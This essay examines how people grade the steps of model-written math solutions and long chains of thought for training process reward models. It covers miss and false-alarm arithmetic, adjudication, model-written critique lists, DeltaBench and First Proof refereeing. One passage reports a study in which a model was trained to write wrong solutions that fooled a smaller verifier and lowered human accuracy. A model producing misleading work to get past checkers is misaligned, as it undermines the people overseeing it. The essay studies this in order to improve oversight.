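| Both of two flag it | 51% | 0.1% | 26 | 255 |
| A majority of three flags it | 21.6% | 0.3% | 13 | 109 |

When half of the steps are wrong, "either of two" leaves the fewest wrong labels, and paying for a third grader and taking a vote leaves more. When errors are rare, "either of two" does worse than a single grader because it rejects so many correct steps. The total number of wrong labels can be misleading, because "both of two" has a fairly low total in the fourth column but misses half of the errors the project is paying graders to find.

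A 3% false alarm rate is high if it applies to every step. One grader would wrongly reject at least one step in 26% of flawless ten-step solutions, and "either of two" would do so in 46%. Skilled graders probably do much better. Zheng and colleagues' first three experts unanimously passed 80% to 96% of flawless solutions, which implies that each expert had a false alarm rate of about 1% to 7% per solution if they erred independently. The table's arithmetic applies equally well to whole solutions.

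### When graders miss the same errors

Assuming that graders miss errors independently is optimistic. If 60% of errors are clear and each grader misses 10% of those, while the other 40% are subtle and each grader misses 60% of those, the average miss rate is still 30%. But flagging a step when either of two graders objects now misses 15% of errors instead of 9%. A majority vote of three misses 27.6%, which is hardly better than the 30% for one grader.

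The vote raises the miss rate on the subtle errors from 60% to 65%, because when most graders miss an error, a majority of three is more likely to miss it than one grader is. Graders can also raise the same false alarm. For example, three who all expect a subtraction in the problem about multiples of 4 and 6 may all reject the correct solution that counts in blocks of twelve.

Adding more graders of the same kind therefore helps less than the table suggests. A grader with different training, or one who solves the problem before reading the solution, might miss different errors.

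### Adjudication

A project can have two people grade every step and bring in a third only when they disagree. If the third grader is no better than the first two, the result is the same as a majority vote of all three, because a third vote can't change the outcome when two graders already agree. In the independent example, with 5% of steps incorrect, the first two graders disagree on only about 8% of steps, so the third has far less to do.

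The project can spend the savings on a better adjudicator. An adjudicator who never made a mistake would cut misses to 9% and false alarms to 0.1%. Adjudicators also have an easier job than the original graders, because they know which step someone objected to and can read why.

But even a perfect adjudicator misses 9% of errors, because she never sees the ones that both graders missed. With the mixture of clear and subtle errors, she misses 15%, and 96% of those are subtle. The labels can therefore look clean, because she has settled every disagreement, and still be wrong about the hardest steps.

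*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used adjudication on a large scale. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 upper-undergraduate or early-graduate problems. All 48 graders had at least taken doctoral-level courses, and each graded only problems in fields where they had published. Two experts independently graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The work took more than 1,000 hours, or about 22 minutes per reading if two people read every proof.

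The experts scored each proof from 0 to 1, wrote a justification and marked where the errors were. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The rubric gives 0.9 to a proof with one small oversight, such as an unexplained fact, and 0.75 to a proof with one small, isolated error. Two experts could find the same flaw and still disagree about whether it was an oversight or an error, and the adjudicator would then have to decide how strict to be. The main text doesn't report how often the experts disagreed or how many problems had only one grader, so it's hard to tell how much the extra graders improved the scores.

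### Discussing disagreements and discarding them

Another option is to let graders debate their disagreements and discard the solutions they still can't agree on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LSR-Ben* for a test set of 3,595 model-written solutions to science and logic problems. Three graders with bachelor's degrees marked the first error in each solution and explained what was wrong. If they didn't all agree, each grader read the others' labels and reasons, and either accepted them or argued against them. In a second round, the graders read the counterarguments and could change their labels again.

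The team kept the majority label and discarded a solution if all three graders still disagreed. It also discarded solutions whose final answer was wrong but in which the graders had found no error. Together, these rules removed about 15% of the data.

Discussion can catch errors that a majority vote would miss. In the independent example, at least one of three graders catches 97% of errors, but a majority catches only 78%. When only one grader notices an error, she may persuade the other two, which should be easy if they just overlooked it. But she might also give in because two people have told her she's wrong. A project can check which happens more often if it stores the labels from before the discussion.

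Sun and colleagues report that all three graders agreed on 76.4% of the solutions they kept, although their figures for the nine subject areas average about 81%. These figures seem to describe agreement after discussion, so they aren't comparable with Zheng's, which come from independent labels.

Discarding disputed steps makes the remaining labels more reliable. If a project kept only the steps on which three independent graders agreed, it would wrongly pass about 7% of the remaining errors, compared with 21.6% under a majority vote. But it would also discard 63% of the incorrect steps, which are the ones it is trying to find, and only 9% of the correct ones. If 5% of the original steps were wrong, only about 2% of the filtered set would be.

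Discarding solutions that graders disagree on also inflates later test scores. Suppose a model grades 90% of 800 clear solutions correctly and 50% of 200 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 82%. The project then discards 150 solutions because its graders couldn't agree, and 140 of these are hard. The same model scores 87% on the remaining 850. Sun's team discarded about 15% of its solutions, and Zheng's team discarded about 30%. Publishing the discarded solutions with every grader's vote would let other researchers see how much leaving them out changes the scores.

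### Answers, reference solutions and written reasons

Showing graders the correct final answer takes almost no extra work. If a solution ends in the wrong answer, the grader knows it contains an error and can keep looking until she finds it. Sun's and Zheng's teams discarded wrong-answer solutions in which graders had found no error, but a project could send these back for another reading instead.

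But a grader who knows that the final answer is right may check the steps less carefully. One compromise is to have her grade the solution first, then show her the correct answer and let her revise her labels. If the project keeps both sets of labels, it can also measure how much seeing the answer changes her grading.

A reference solution helps a grader who doesn't know how to solve the problem, but it may lead her to treat a different method as a mistake. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it used a different method from the reference.

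*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found evidence of this problem in OpenAI's o3-mini, which it compared with teaching assistants on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The model had the instructor's solution and sometimes marked students down for taking a significantly different approach. It also penalised students for skipping steps when the course allowed it. Graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same verdict on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, while o3-mini matched the graduate assistants 67% of the time. When the assistants disagreed with each other, it was often because one had missed an error.

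The benefit of reference solutions is also easier to test on models than on people. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight models the official solution along with each proof to grade. The models' grading accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and the team considers the gains too small to be significant. People might benefit more, especially on problems they can't solve themselves, but this test doesn't show that.

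Written reasons show why graders disagree and give them something to discuss. They may also slow down a grader who has started clicking "correct" out of habit, but only if she must also give a reason for passing a solution. Dekoninck's graders had to justify every verdict, while Sun's had to explain only the errors they found. If graders have to explain only rejections, passing a solution is quicker, which could lead them to miss more errors.

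### Model-written lists of possible problems

A model can also read the solution first and tell the grader where to look. The o4-mini summaries in the Open Proof Corpus listed up to four possible problems in each proof, most serious first, with a location and a short explanation for each. The prompt told the model not to give a verdict on the proof. The model also had to report anything it was unsure about and any step that the proof called trivial, even if the step really was trivial, so graders had to expect warnings about sound steps.

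The graders said that the lists made them significantly faster and better at finding errors. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts didn't change significantly, so Dekoninck's team concluded that the lists had introduced no bias.

That conclusion is too strong. Graders had labelled only several hundred proofs before the lists arrived, so a rise in agreement of three or four percentage points might have been indistinguishable from chance. The team also kept changing the mix of problems and, partway through, replaced one of the models that wrote the proofs. Even a clear increase would have been ambiguous, because graders who became more accurate would also agree more often with a fairly accurate model. The team was more careful in experiments where o4-mini chose which proofs to submit for grading, and withheld the lists from graders.

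OpenAI researchers had already tried similar help. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques for human evaluators. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) built on that work with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that critiques code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs that contractors had planted than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent about 50 minutes on each review.

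In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could edit it. Their reviews covered the serious problems more completely than those of contractors working alone. They also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews. The contractors mainly removed false claims from CriticGPT's reviews and didn't make them more complete.

In the same paper, CriticGPT examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers rated flawless. These figures don't show a fourfold improvement, because the 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If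 it flagged a quarter of the answers, reviewers with critiques would have marked down 6% of the total, the same share as without critiques. The comparison also doesn't show whether the lower ratings were right.

CriticGPT is now old, and it worked mainly on code. A trial with current models and mathematical steps would be much more useful, but none seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Mahinpei's teaching assistants all graded without help. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), tutors checked and corrected a model's grades for exercises in a numerical computing course. They left 182 of 277 scores (66%) unchanged, but no tutors graded the same work unaided, so we can't tell how many of those scores they would have chosen themselves.

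### How a shared list can undo double grading

There is a good case for giving a list to a single grader. Suppose she misses 30% of errors on her own, and the list includes 60% of the errors, all of which she confirms. If she still misses 30% of the unlisted errors, her overall miss rate falls to 12%. She may look less carefully at steps the list doesn't mention, but even if she misses 60% of the unlisted errors, her overall miss rate is only 24%. The list raises her miss rate only if she misses more than 75% of the unlisted errors.

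If two such graders read the same list, and the project rejects a step when either of them flags it, they both miss an unlisted error 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Since 40% of errors are unlisted, 14.4% of all errors get through. Two unaided graders working independently would have let through only 9%. The list makes the pair less accurate even though it improves each grader, because both are less careful on the same steps.

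If only one of the two sees the list, the pair misses 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 7.2% of errors, which is better than giving it to both or to neither. (This assumes that the errors missing from the list are no harder for the unaided grader than other errors, which is optimistic.)

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critiques may remove some human biases but may also introduce new, consistent ones, which could harm a model that learns from the labels.

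A model can also influence graders through the rubric they use. For QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubric for each problem, and the experts then revised it to fit their own standards. When the team tested seven models as judges, GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts' scores in more fields than any other. It may have been the best judge, but its drafts could also have shifted the experts' standards towards its own. Gonzalez's team found that judges hardly favoured proofs by models from their own family, but that doesn't show whether the rubrics influenced the experts.

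A trial could test for both kinds of dependence on a list. Researchers would plant errors in solutions, list only some of them, and add a few false warnings to the list. They would then give the list to a random half of the graders. If these graders caught fewer of the unlisted errors than the other half did, it would mean they were checking less carefully. If they also rejected more of the falsely flagged steps, it would mean they were copying the model.

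### Choosing a scheme for the budget

The cost of grading a step varies widely. Sun and colleagues paid $2 for each label of a whole solution, and each label took about ten minutes. Three labels for a solution of average length cost about 44 cents a step, not counting discussion and management. Pandit's expert grading with three rounds of review would cost about $67 a step at the rate estimated earlier.

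| Readings per solution | Scheme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One | One grader, with a second look at wrong-answer solutions she passed | Her misses in solutions with right answers |
| Between one and two | One grader, with a second reader for selected solutions | Errors in passed solutions that nobody rereads |
| Slightly more than two | Two independent graders, with an expert for disagreements | Errors that both graders miss |
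| Three or more | Three independent graders, then discussion | Errors that all three miss |

In the second scheme, the project has to decide which solutions to reread. When errors are rare, it makes sense to start with the rejections. In the example with 50 errors in 1,000 steps, one grader rejects about 64 steps, and 45% of those rejections are false alarms, so a second reader can remove many wrong labels for little money. She should see the first grader's reason, because otherwise she may overlook a real error and restore the step. When errors are common, the second reader will find more mistakes among the solutions the first grader passed, especially on hard problems.

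The third scheme is probably the best default for a project that can afford it. At least one of the two graders should work without a model's list, and the expert should spend some of her time on solutions that both graders passed. The fourth scheme suits a small test set, where each wrong label affects the scores of every model tested on it. It's safer not to use model-written lists for such a set, because a tested model could get credit for missing the same errors as the model that wrote the lists.

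## Grading long chains of thought

Those schemes suit short solutions, which a grader can read in minutes and remember. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, write far more. This working is called the model's chain of thought. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives averages for four sets of problems. AIME is an invitational exam for strong American high-school students, and the last column counts words such as "rethink" and "reconsider".

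| Problems | Tokens per chain | Steps per chain | Words that signal rethinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,339 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| MATH | 5,376 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 8,150 | 17.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 12,908 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The step counts look manageable only because the team trained its model to write in large steps. A step on an AIME problem averages 500 tokens, or about 375 words at three quarters of a word per token, which is several times the length of the whole solution to x³ = 5x² − 6x.

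Long chains of thought are also hard to grade because a step can rely on an assumption the model has already dropped. Suppose a model writes "Maybe n is even" on line 12, explores this for forty lines and gives up. On line 160 it uses a formula that it derived by assuming n was even. Line 12 is only a guess, so it isn't wrong, and the forty lines may all be valid. The error is on line 160, but a grader will see it only if she remembers that the formula depends on the guess from line 12.

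### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger attempts to have people grade long chains of thought. Its dataset, DeltaBench, has 1,236 samples: 562 in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 in general reasoning. The chains came from three early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

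The team asked graders to label sections of each chain rather than every step. A program split each chain at blank lines, and GPT-4 then grouped the pieces into sections that each dealt with one subtask, such as analysing the problem or verifying a calculation. A chain has 16 sections on average, and the team split up any section with more than 50 steps.

Graders answered four questions about each section:

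- Does it try a new strategy?
- Is it useful for reaching the right answer?
- Does it contain an error? If so, the grader recorded the first wrong step, explained the error and corrected it.
- Does the model reflect on its earlier work, and is the reflection correct?

A dead end can be useless without being wrong, so labeling usefulness and correctness separately avoids the confusion in PRM800K's neutral label. But usefulness depends on how the solution turns out, so a grader can't judge a step's usefulness before reading the rest. In these chains, graders found 27% of sections redundant and about 68% of reflections useless.

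DeltaBench's graders held degrees in the subjects they graded. The team lists 61 people with master's degrees and 13 with doctorates, including 29 mathematicians. Each sample had three graders and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks across the dataset. The graders came from three sources, and the team gave these sources some of the same chains so it could calculate a consistency rate. The graders had to revise their work if the rate was too low. He et al. don't publish the rate, so DeltaBench doesn't show how well people agree on long chains. They acknowledge that subjective bias may remain.

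Grading cost about $15 a sample, or a little under a dollar a section. If that covered all three graders and both reviewers, each would have received about $3 for a text that takes about 14 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Either the $15 covers only part of the procedure, or some of them read quickly. The team also chose chains that automatic checks had marked as probably wrong, so its graders had good reason to expect errors.

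### When a model corrects itself

DeltaBench's graders marked every section that contained an error, rather than stopping at the first. Stopping at the first error works poorly for grading a model that notices its mistakes.

Yang and colleagues give an example of a chain of thought that shows why. The problem gives the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed was 1.6, second to Evelyn's. The model at first divides time by distance instead of distance by time.

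| Step | What the model does | First-error rule | Persistence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Restates the problem and plans the calculation | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Gets Evelyn's speed right but gives Briana's as 0.625 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 6 | Works out the other three speeds and ranks Carla second | Incorrect or unlabelled | Incorrect |
| 7 | Repeats the ranking | Incorrect or unlabelled | Incorrect |
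| 8 | Rechecks Briana's speed by dividing 2.5 by 4 again | Incorrect or unlabelled | Incorrect |
| 9 | Notices the mistake, gets 1.6 and corrects the ranking | Incorrect or unlabelled | Correct |
| 10–11 | Confirms the speeds and answers "Briana" | Incorrect or unlabelled | Correct |

Labeling everything after the first error as incorrect, as Uesato and colleagues did, mislabels steps 9 to 11, which contain the correction and the right answer. Discarding everything after the first error, as Lightman and colleagues mostly did, loses six of the eleven steps, including the model's recovery.

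The last column follows two rules that Yang and colleagues wrote for long chains. Under error propagation, a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach.

These rules suit the example better, but graders would still have to interpret them. Step 6 calculates three speeds without using Briana's, and all three are right to within rounding, so the label "incorrect" fits only the ranking at the end. If the model had put Debra's speed in a separate step, that step wouldn't clearly be incorrect under the rules as the paper states them, because it doesn't build on the error. Under the stricter instructions the team gave its labelling model, any step after an error is incorrect unless it corrects the error or introduces a new idea, so "2.8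 / 5.6 = 0.5" would be incorrect.

Step 9 is also flawed, because the model rejects its old result partly on the nonsensical claim that "2.5 should not be greater than 4". A strict grader could refuse to call this a proper correction. She could also object to step 4, where the model infers that the runners kept a constant speed because it is given only their total distances and times. That inference is unjustified but harmless, since calculating average speed doesn't require constant speed.

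A model may also correct only some of the results affected by an error. Suppose it mistakes a diameter for a radius, uses it to find an area and a circumference, and later corrects only the area. The circumference is still wrong. A grader could number each error, list the steps that rely on it, and note where the model repairs it, though this takes longer than stopping at the first error.

There is no good measure yet of how consistently people apply these rules. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the labels for Yang's training data, and people with bachelor's and graduate degrees then checked labels on a test set. They accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, compared with 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. But they saw each label and its explanation before judging it, so the 96.3% doesn't measure how often independent graders agree.

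The extra labels seem to help a little in training. The team trained two PRMs on the same chains, one with every label and the other with labels only up to the first error. The first PRM selected right answers to 23.3% of AIME problems and the second to 20.0%. The exam has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

### How false flags add up

A false alarm rate that does little harm in ten-step solutions can cause a grader to wrongly flag a step in most long chains. If she rejects 1% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, she will pass every step in only about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰) of sound 200-step chains and wrongly flag at least one step in the other 87%.

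| False alarms per correct step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |

To keep false flags to one sound 200-step chain in ten, a grader could make only about one false alarm in 1,900 steps. (If her false alarms cluster, for example because she dislikes one model's notation, fewer chains will have one.)

The first-error rule makes false flags more harmful in long chains because each one ends the grading. A grader who wrongly flags 1% of correct steps would label an average of 87 steps of a sound 200-step chain before finishing or stopping at a false flag. If the first real error is at step 150, she must pass 149 correct steps to reach it, which she does only 22% of the time. A project could easily mistake these early stops for an inability to spot late errors.

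Grouping steps into sections doesn't by itself reduce the share of sound chains that get flagged. If 200 steps are grouped into 16 sections, the same grader would wrongly reject about 12% of sound sections and would still flag at least one section in 87% of sound chains. Grouping helps only if graders raise fewer false alarms when they can see a whole subtask, which is plausible, but DeltaBench didn't test it.

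Having a second reader check only the flagged steps saves work. If the grader continued past the first flag, a sound 200-step chain would produce about two false flags, so the second reader would need to examine two passages and whatever they rely on. Under a first-error rule, the grader stops at the first flag, so if the second reader overturns it, someone has to resume grading from that step.

### Attention and reading time

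A grader who spends half a minute on each step needs 100 minutes to grade 200 steps, which is close to the two hours after which most of Fagan's inspection teams began to miss more errors. She can take a break, but then she may forget an assumption that matters later. An average AIME chain has nearly 10,000 words, and just reading it at an ordinary pace takes about 40 minutes.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had people check solutions to grade-school problems under a time limit. As the researchers trained a model to write correct solutions that a smaller model could verify, people judged its solutions more accurately. When they trained it to write wrong solutions that fooled the smaller model, people judged them less accurately. They also found that training only for right answers could make solutions harder to follow.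 So the way a solution is written can affect how accurately people grade it, even when the problem is easy. The study doesn't show how much the time limit reduced accuracy, and its solutions were much shorter than modern chains of thought.

He et al. measured how length affects grading by models, not people. General language models that read the whole chain were worse at finding errors in chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than in chains of 1,000 to 3,000. PRMs, which scored one section at a time, varied less with length but were worse overall. All of these models are old, and people may not follow either pattern. A person who reads one section at a time would probably stay more alert to slips within it, but might lose track of what earlier sections had assumed.

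Padding also makes the reading harder. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, mathematicians complain that models bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. A careful reader may have lost much of her patience by the time she reaches the mistake.

### Research-level proofs in 2026

The First Proof project has the best-documented human grading of research-level proofs by models. Its organisers are mathematicians who pose problems they have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026), the February report on the first ten problems, set no formal grading scheme and left assessment to human experts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some of the submitted solutions proved nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI also entered, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that correctness is hard to establish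 without expert review. One of OpenAI's attempts looked likely to be correct until experts and other readers criticised it, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

The organisers therefore arranged formal refereeing for the next ten problems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems and collected 39 write-ups of up to 12 pages each. They recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and gave every write-up to two or three of them. The referees met at Harvard for two days. Each read at most four write-ups and didn't know which system had written them.

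The editors used the reports to give each write-up one of four ratings. They rated 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor or major could ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without wanting to see the correction. This question is clearer than asking how serious an error is, and a step-labelling project could use it to separate small gaps from large ones.

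A write-up could pass with some wrong steps, because a verdict of minor revisions counted as a pass. That verdict covered write-ups with a few easily corrected errors, as well as correct proofs with missing citations or poor exposition. Anyone who wants step labels would have to go back to the referee reports.

The referees mostly recommended the same verdict, though the organisers don't publish an agreement rate. The referees could also ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't fully independent. They debated one write-up that wrongly claimed a key fact was already in the literature. They thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they disagreed about whether to reject the write-up or ask for major revisions. A step grader would have the same trouble judging a gap that even experts can't readily fill.

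The models often explained routine parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest step, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". One write-up attributed a theorem to an earlier paper that contained no such theorem, and the supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved. Another cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have had trouble pinpointing that error. By contrast, some IMProofBench graders rejected valid citations.

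Even correct proofs could be hard to grade. One referee found no technical flaw in a proof but called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its arguments were interleaved and unmotivated.

Referee reports aren't complete lists of errors either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the second batch to build a test set of 16 proofs, 13 of which contain a total of 24 errors. Referees may have stopped listing errors after finding a fatal one, as a BMJ reviewer did. A model that finds a real but unlisted error could therefore lose marks for a false alarm.

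Two or three referees graded each submission in First Proof's third batch on a scale from −1 to 1. Declining a problem scored zero, so a system could do better by declining than by submitting a bad proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. Counting an average of at least 0.5 as a pass, the five systems passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems. The pass mark again allows minor errors. These results shouldn't be pooled with the second batch's, because the problems and the scoring differ.

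Refereeing would be hard to scale up because it takes so many experts. At the second batch's ratio of referees to write-ups, grading 700 write-ups would take about 540 experts two days. Results can also come out before anyone has refereed them. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every inference. None had been peer-reviewed when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on them.

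### Grading less than the whole chain

A project that can't afford to have people read everything has several cheaper options, each of which leaves something unchecked.

| What is graded | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|
| A random sample of sections | Errors in the other sections, and links between distant lines |
| The steps that the conclusion relies on | Abandoned attempts, and any dependency the grader overlooks |
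| A cleaned-up write-up | The original chain, including errors that the rewriting removed |
| A formal proof, checked by a program | Whether the formal statement means what it should, and every step of the prose |

Random sampling works for estimating how common errors are across many chains, but not for deciding whether a single chain is sound. If one of a chain's 16 sections is flawed and a grader reads four at random, she has only a 25% chance of reading the flawed one.

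Working backwards from the conclusion is better for a single chain. The grader finds the steps that the last line relies on, then the steps those rely on, and skips the dead ends. She has to notice every dependency, though, including unstated ones such as a formula reused from an abandoned attempt.

Some evaluations grade only the conclusion of an argument. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a language model graded the system's results on the third batch by comparing them with the published answers. A proof with the right conclusion but faulty intermediate steps could pass this check, and the paper states that these grades aren't proof reviews.

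First Proof's referees graded write-ups, which is suitable for testing whether a system can prove a theorem but less suitable for training a PRM that will score raw chains. If a model makes an error in its chain, repairs it and leaves both out of the write-up, graders will label every step "correct", and the PRM's training data will contain no example of the error or the repair. A write-up can also introduce an error that wasn't in the chain.

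Formal checking can verify a proof without relying on a reader's attention. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE points out about OpenAI's August results.

Even careful people get formal statements wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 published theorems into formal statements by hand and reviewed the translations. Language models then searched the translations for mistakes, and the team checked what the models found. The team had mistranslated 11 of the 50 theorems, so a program could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. For another 7, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

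A formal proof of a chain's conclusion doesn't show which steps in the chain are correct. The proof may take a different route, and a chain full of errors can still end in a true theorem.

Graders often can't see the raw chain. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement about the August results, which said that people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and that OpenAI was also releasing "a model's narration of its thinking process". A grader can check whether a narration makes sense, but not whether it omits a false start or glosses over a mistake. Outside researchers who want to label self-corrections therefore have to use models whose developers show the full chain, and the labels they produce may not describe how the strongest models go wrong.

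## How wrong labels change a process reward model

Whatever method a project uses to grade solutions, some of its step labels will be wrong. Developers then train the PRM on all the labels, with nothing to mark the wrong ones.

### The PRM predicts the label

Developers usually train PRMs with the cross-entropy loss. For a step that the PRM gives a score s between 0 and 1, with a label y of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect,

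loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

If the grader passed the step, the loss is −log s, which is close to zero when s is near 1 and very large when s is near 0. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all labelled steps. Suppose the model gives 100 steps the same score s, and graders passed 70 of them. The average loss for those steps is lowest at s = 0.70, whether or not the graders were right.

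Let q be the probability that a step is correct, given everything the PRM can detect about it. If graders reject a share f of such steps when they are correct (false alarms) and pass a share m when they are incorrect (misses), then

P(labelled correct) = (1 − f)q + m(1 − q)

The first term covers the correct steps that graders pass, and the second covers the errors they miss. A PRM that fits its data perfectly gives this probability as its score. If graders make no mistakes, f and m are zero and the score is q. Real PRMs don't fit their data perfectly, so they also make their own mistakes.

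### Random mistakes and concentrated ones

Suppose f is 0.03 and m is 0.3 for every kind of step. A step that is certainly correct then scores 0.97, and one that is certainly incorrect scores 0.30. All other steps score between these two values, in the same order as they would without the random mistakes. The order stays the same as long as f and m add up to less than 1.

A developer who knows the two rates can correct for this by raising the cutoff. A step with an even chance of being correct now scores 0.635, so that is a sensible cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 would pass steps with only a 30% chance of being correct. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large PRM slightly favoured positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they rejected any step that it gave more than a 20% chance of being negative. Missed errors would produce this kind of bias, but they don't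 say what caused it.

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model only on whether final answers were correct. This makes for poor step labels, because every sound step in a solution with a wrong answer counts as incorrect. Yet the model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77%. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning may lead to the desired result more often.

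Grading mistakes do more harm when they are concentrated on one kind of error than when they are spread evenly. Suppose graders miss 5% of clear errors but 70% of subtle ones. A perfectly fitted PRM scores the clear errors at 0.05 and the subtle ones at 0.70, so the subtle errors pass any ordinary cutoff. Collecting more labels from the same graders doesn't fix this, because it only brings the PRM's score for subtle errors closer to 0.70.

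False alarms can also be concentrated on one kind of step. If graders reject an unfamiliar but correct method 40% of the time, the PRM scores it at 0.60, which is lower than its score for the subtle error. No cutoff can then accept the correct method and reject the error.

Often a PRM can't classify a step as right or wrong with certainty. Suppose 80% of the divisions by a variable in its training data are harmless, and the model can't distinguish them from the harmful ones. With correct labels, it would score all of these divisions at 0.80. If graders pass all the harmless ones but also miss 70% of the harmful ones, the score rises to 0.94, which gives little warning that a fifth of these divisions are harmful.

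Human mistakes are probably closer to the concentrated kind, since graders seem to find some errors much harder to see than others.

### Scoring a whole solution

Lightman's team scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which lets small distortions in those scores build up. The table shows the scores a perfectly fitted PRM would give three solutions if graders rejected 3% of correct steps and missed 70% of subtle errors.

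| Solution | Product with faultless labels | Product with these labels | Lowest step score with these labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 10 steps | 1 | 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74 | 0.97 |
| One subtle error, 10 steps | 0 | 0.97⁹ × 0.70 ≈ 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Sound, 25 steps | 1 | 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47 | 0.97 |

The sound 25-step solution scores below the flawed 10-step one. Each extra step lowers a sound solution's score by another 3%, so a sound solution with 21 or more steps scores below the flawed one. Using the lowest step score instead of the product puts the three solutions in the right order here.

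Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying step scores creates a slight bias against longer solutions. The bias did little harm in their main test, perhaps because competing solutions to the same MATH problem had similar lengths. In that test, ranking solutions by the product worked slightly better than ranking them by their lowest step score. A false alarm rate of 3% per step is also high for skilled graders. At 0.3%, a sound solution would need 128 steps to fall behind the flawed one. Solutions to school problems are almost never that long, but a long chain of thought can easily have 200 steps.

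### When grading stops at the first error

Under the first-error rule, a miss and a false alarm change different parts of the training data. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives the usual training objective for this rule. If the label puts the first error at step j, training maximises

log P(step j is incorrect) + Σ log P(step t is correct), summed over every step t before j

If the label is "no error", the first term drops out and the sum covers every step. Steps after a labeled error don't appear in the formula, so they have no effect on training.

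If a grader misses the division by x in step 3 of the solution to x³ = 5x² − 6x and marks every step correct, training on those labels raises the PRM's scores for all six steps. Only graders who miss an error label the steps after it, so nearly all of those labels will be "correct". This is why the flawed solution in the table gets 0.97 for the steps after its error as well as for those before it.

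A grader who wrongly rejects step 2 lowers the PRM's score for a sound step. Grading also stops there, so the division by x is left out of the training data. The PRM loses an example of a mistake, although it isn't taught that the division is correct. Such losses mostly affect late errors. With a 3% false alarm rate, a grader reaches an error at step 10 only 76% of the time. The formula for P(labelled correct) still describes the steps that graders reach, so the missing labels reduce the PRM's evidence about late steps without biasing it.

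Uesato and colleagues label every step after the first error as incorrect, so one false alarm marks the rest of the solution incorrect too. At the same 3% false-alarm rate, step 10 of a correct solution is labelled correct 74% of the time, and step 25 only 47%. A PRM trained on these labels would learn to give late steps lower scores even in correct solutions. The percentages match the products in the table because each label means "everything so far is correct". Multiplying this PRM's scores would therefore count the same false alarm many times.

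PRM800K's graders knew the correct final answer. A grader who missed an error and then saw that the solution's answer was wrong would know she had to reject some step. If she rejected a later step that was correct, her labels would add both a miss and a false alarm to the training data.

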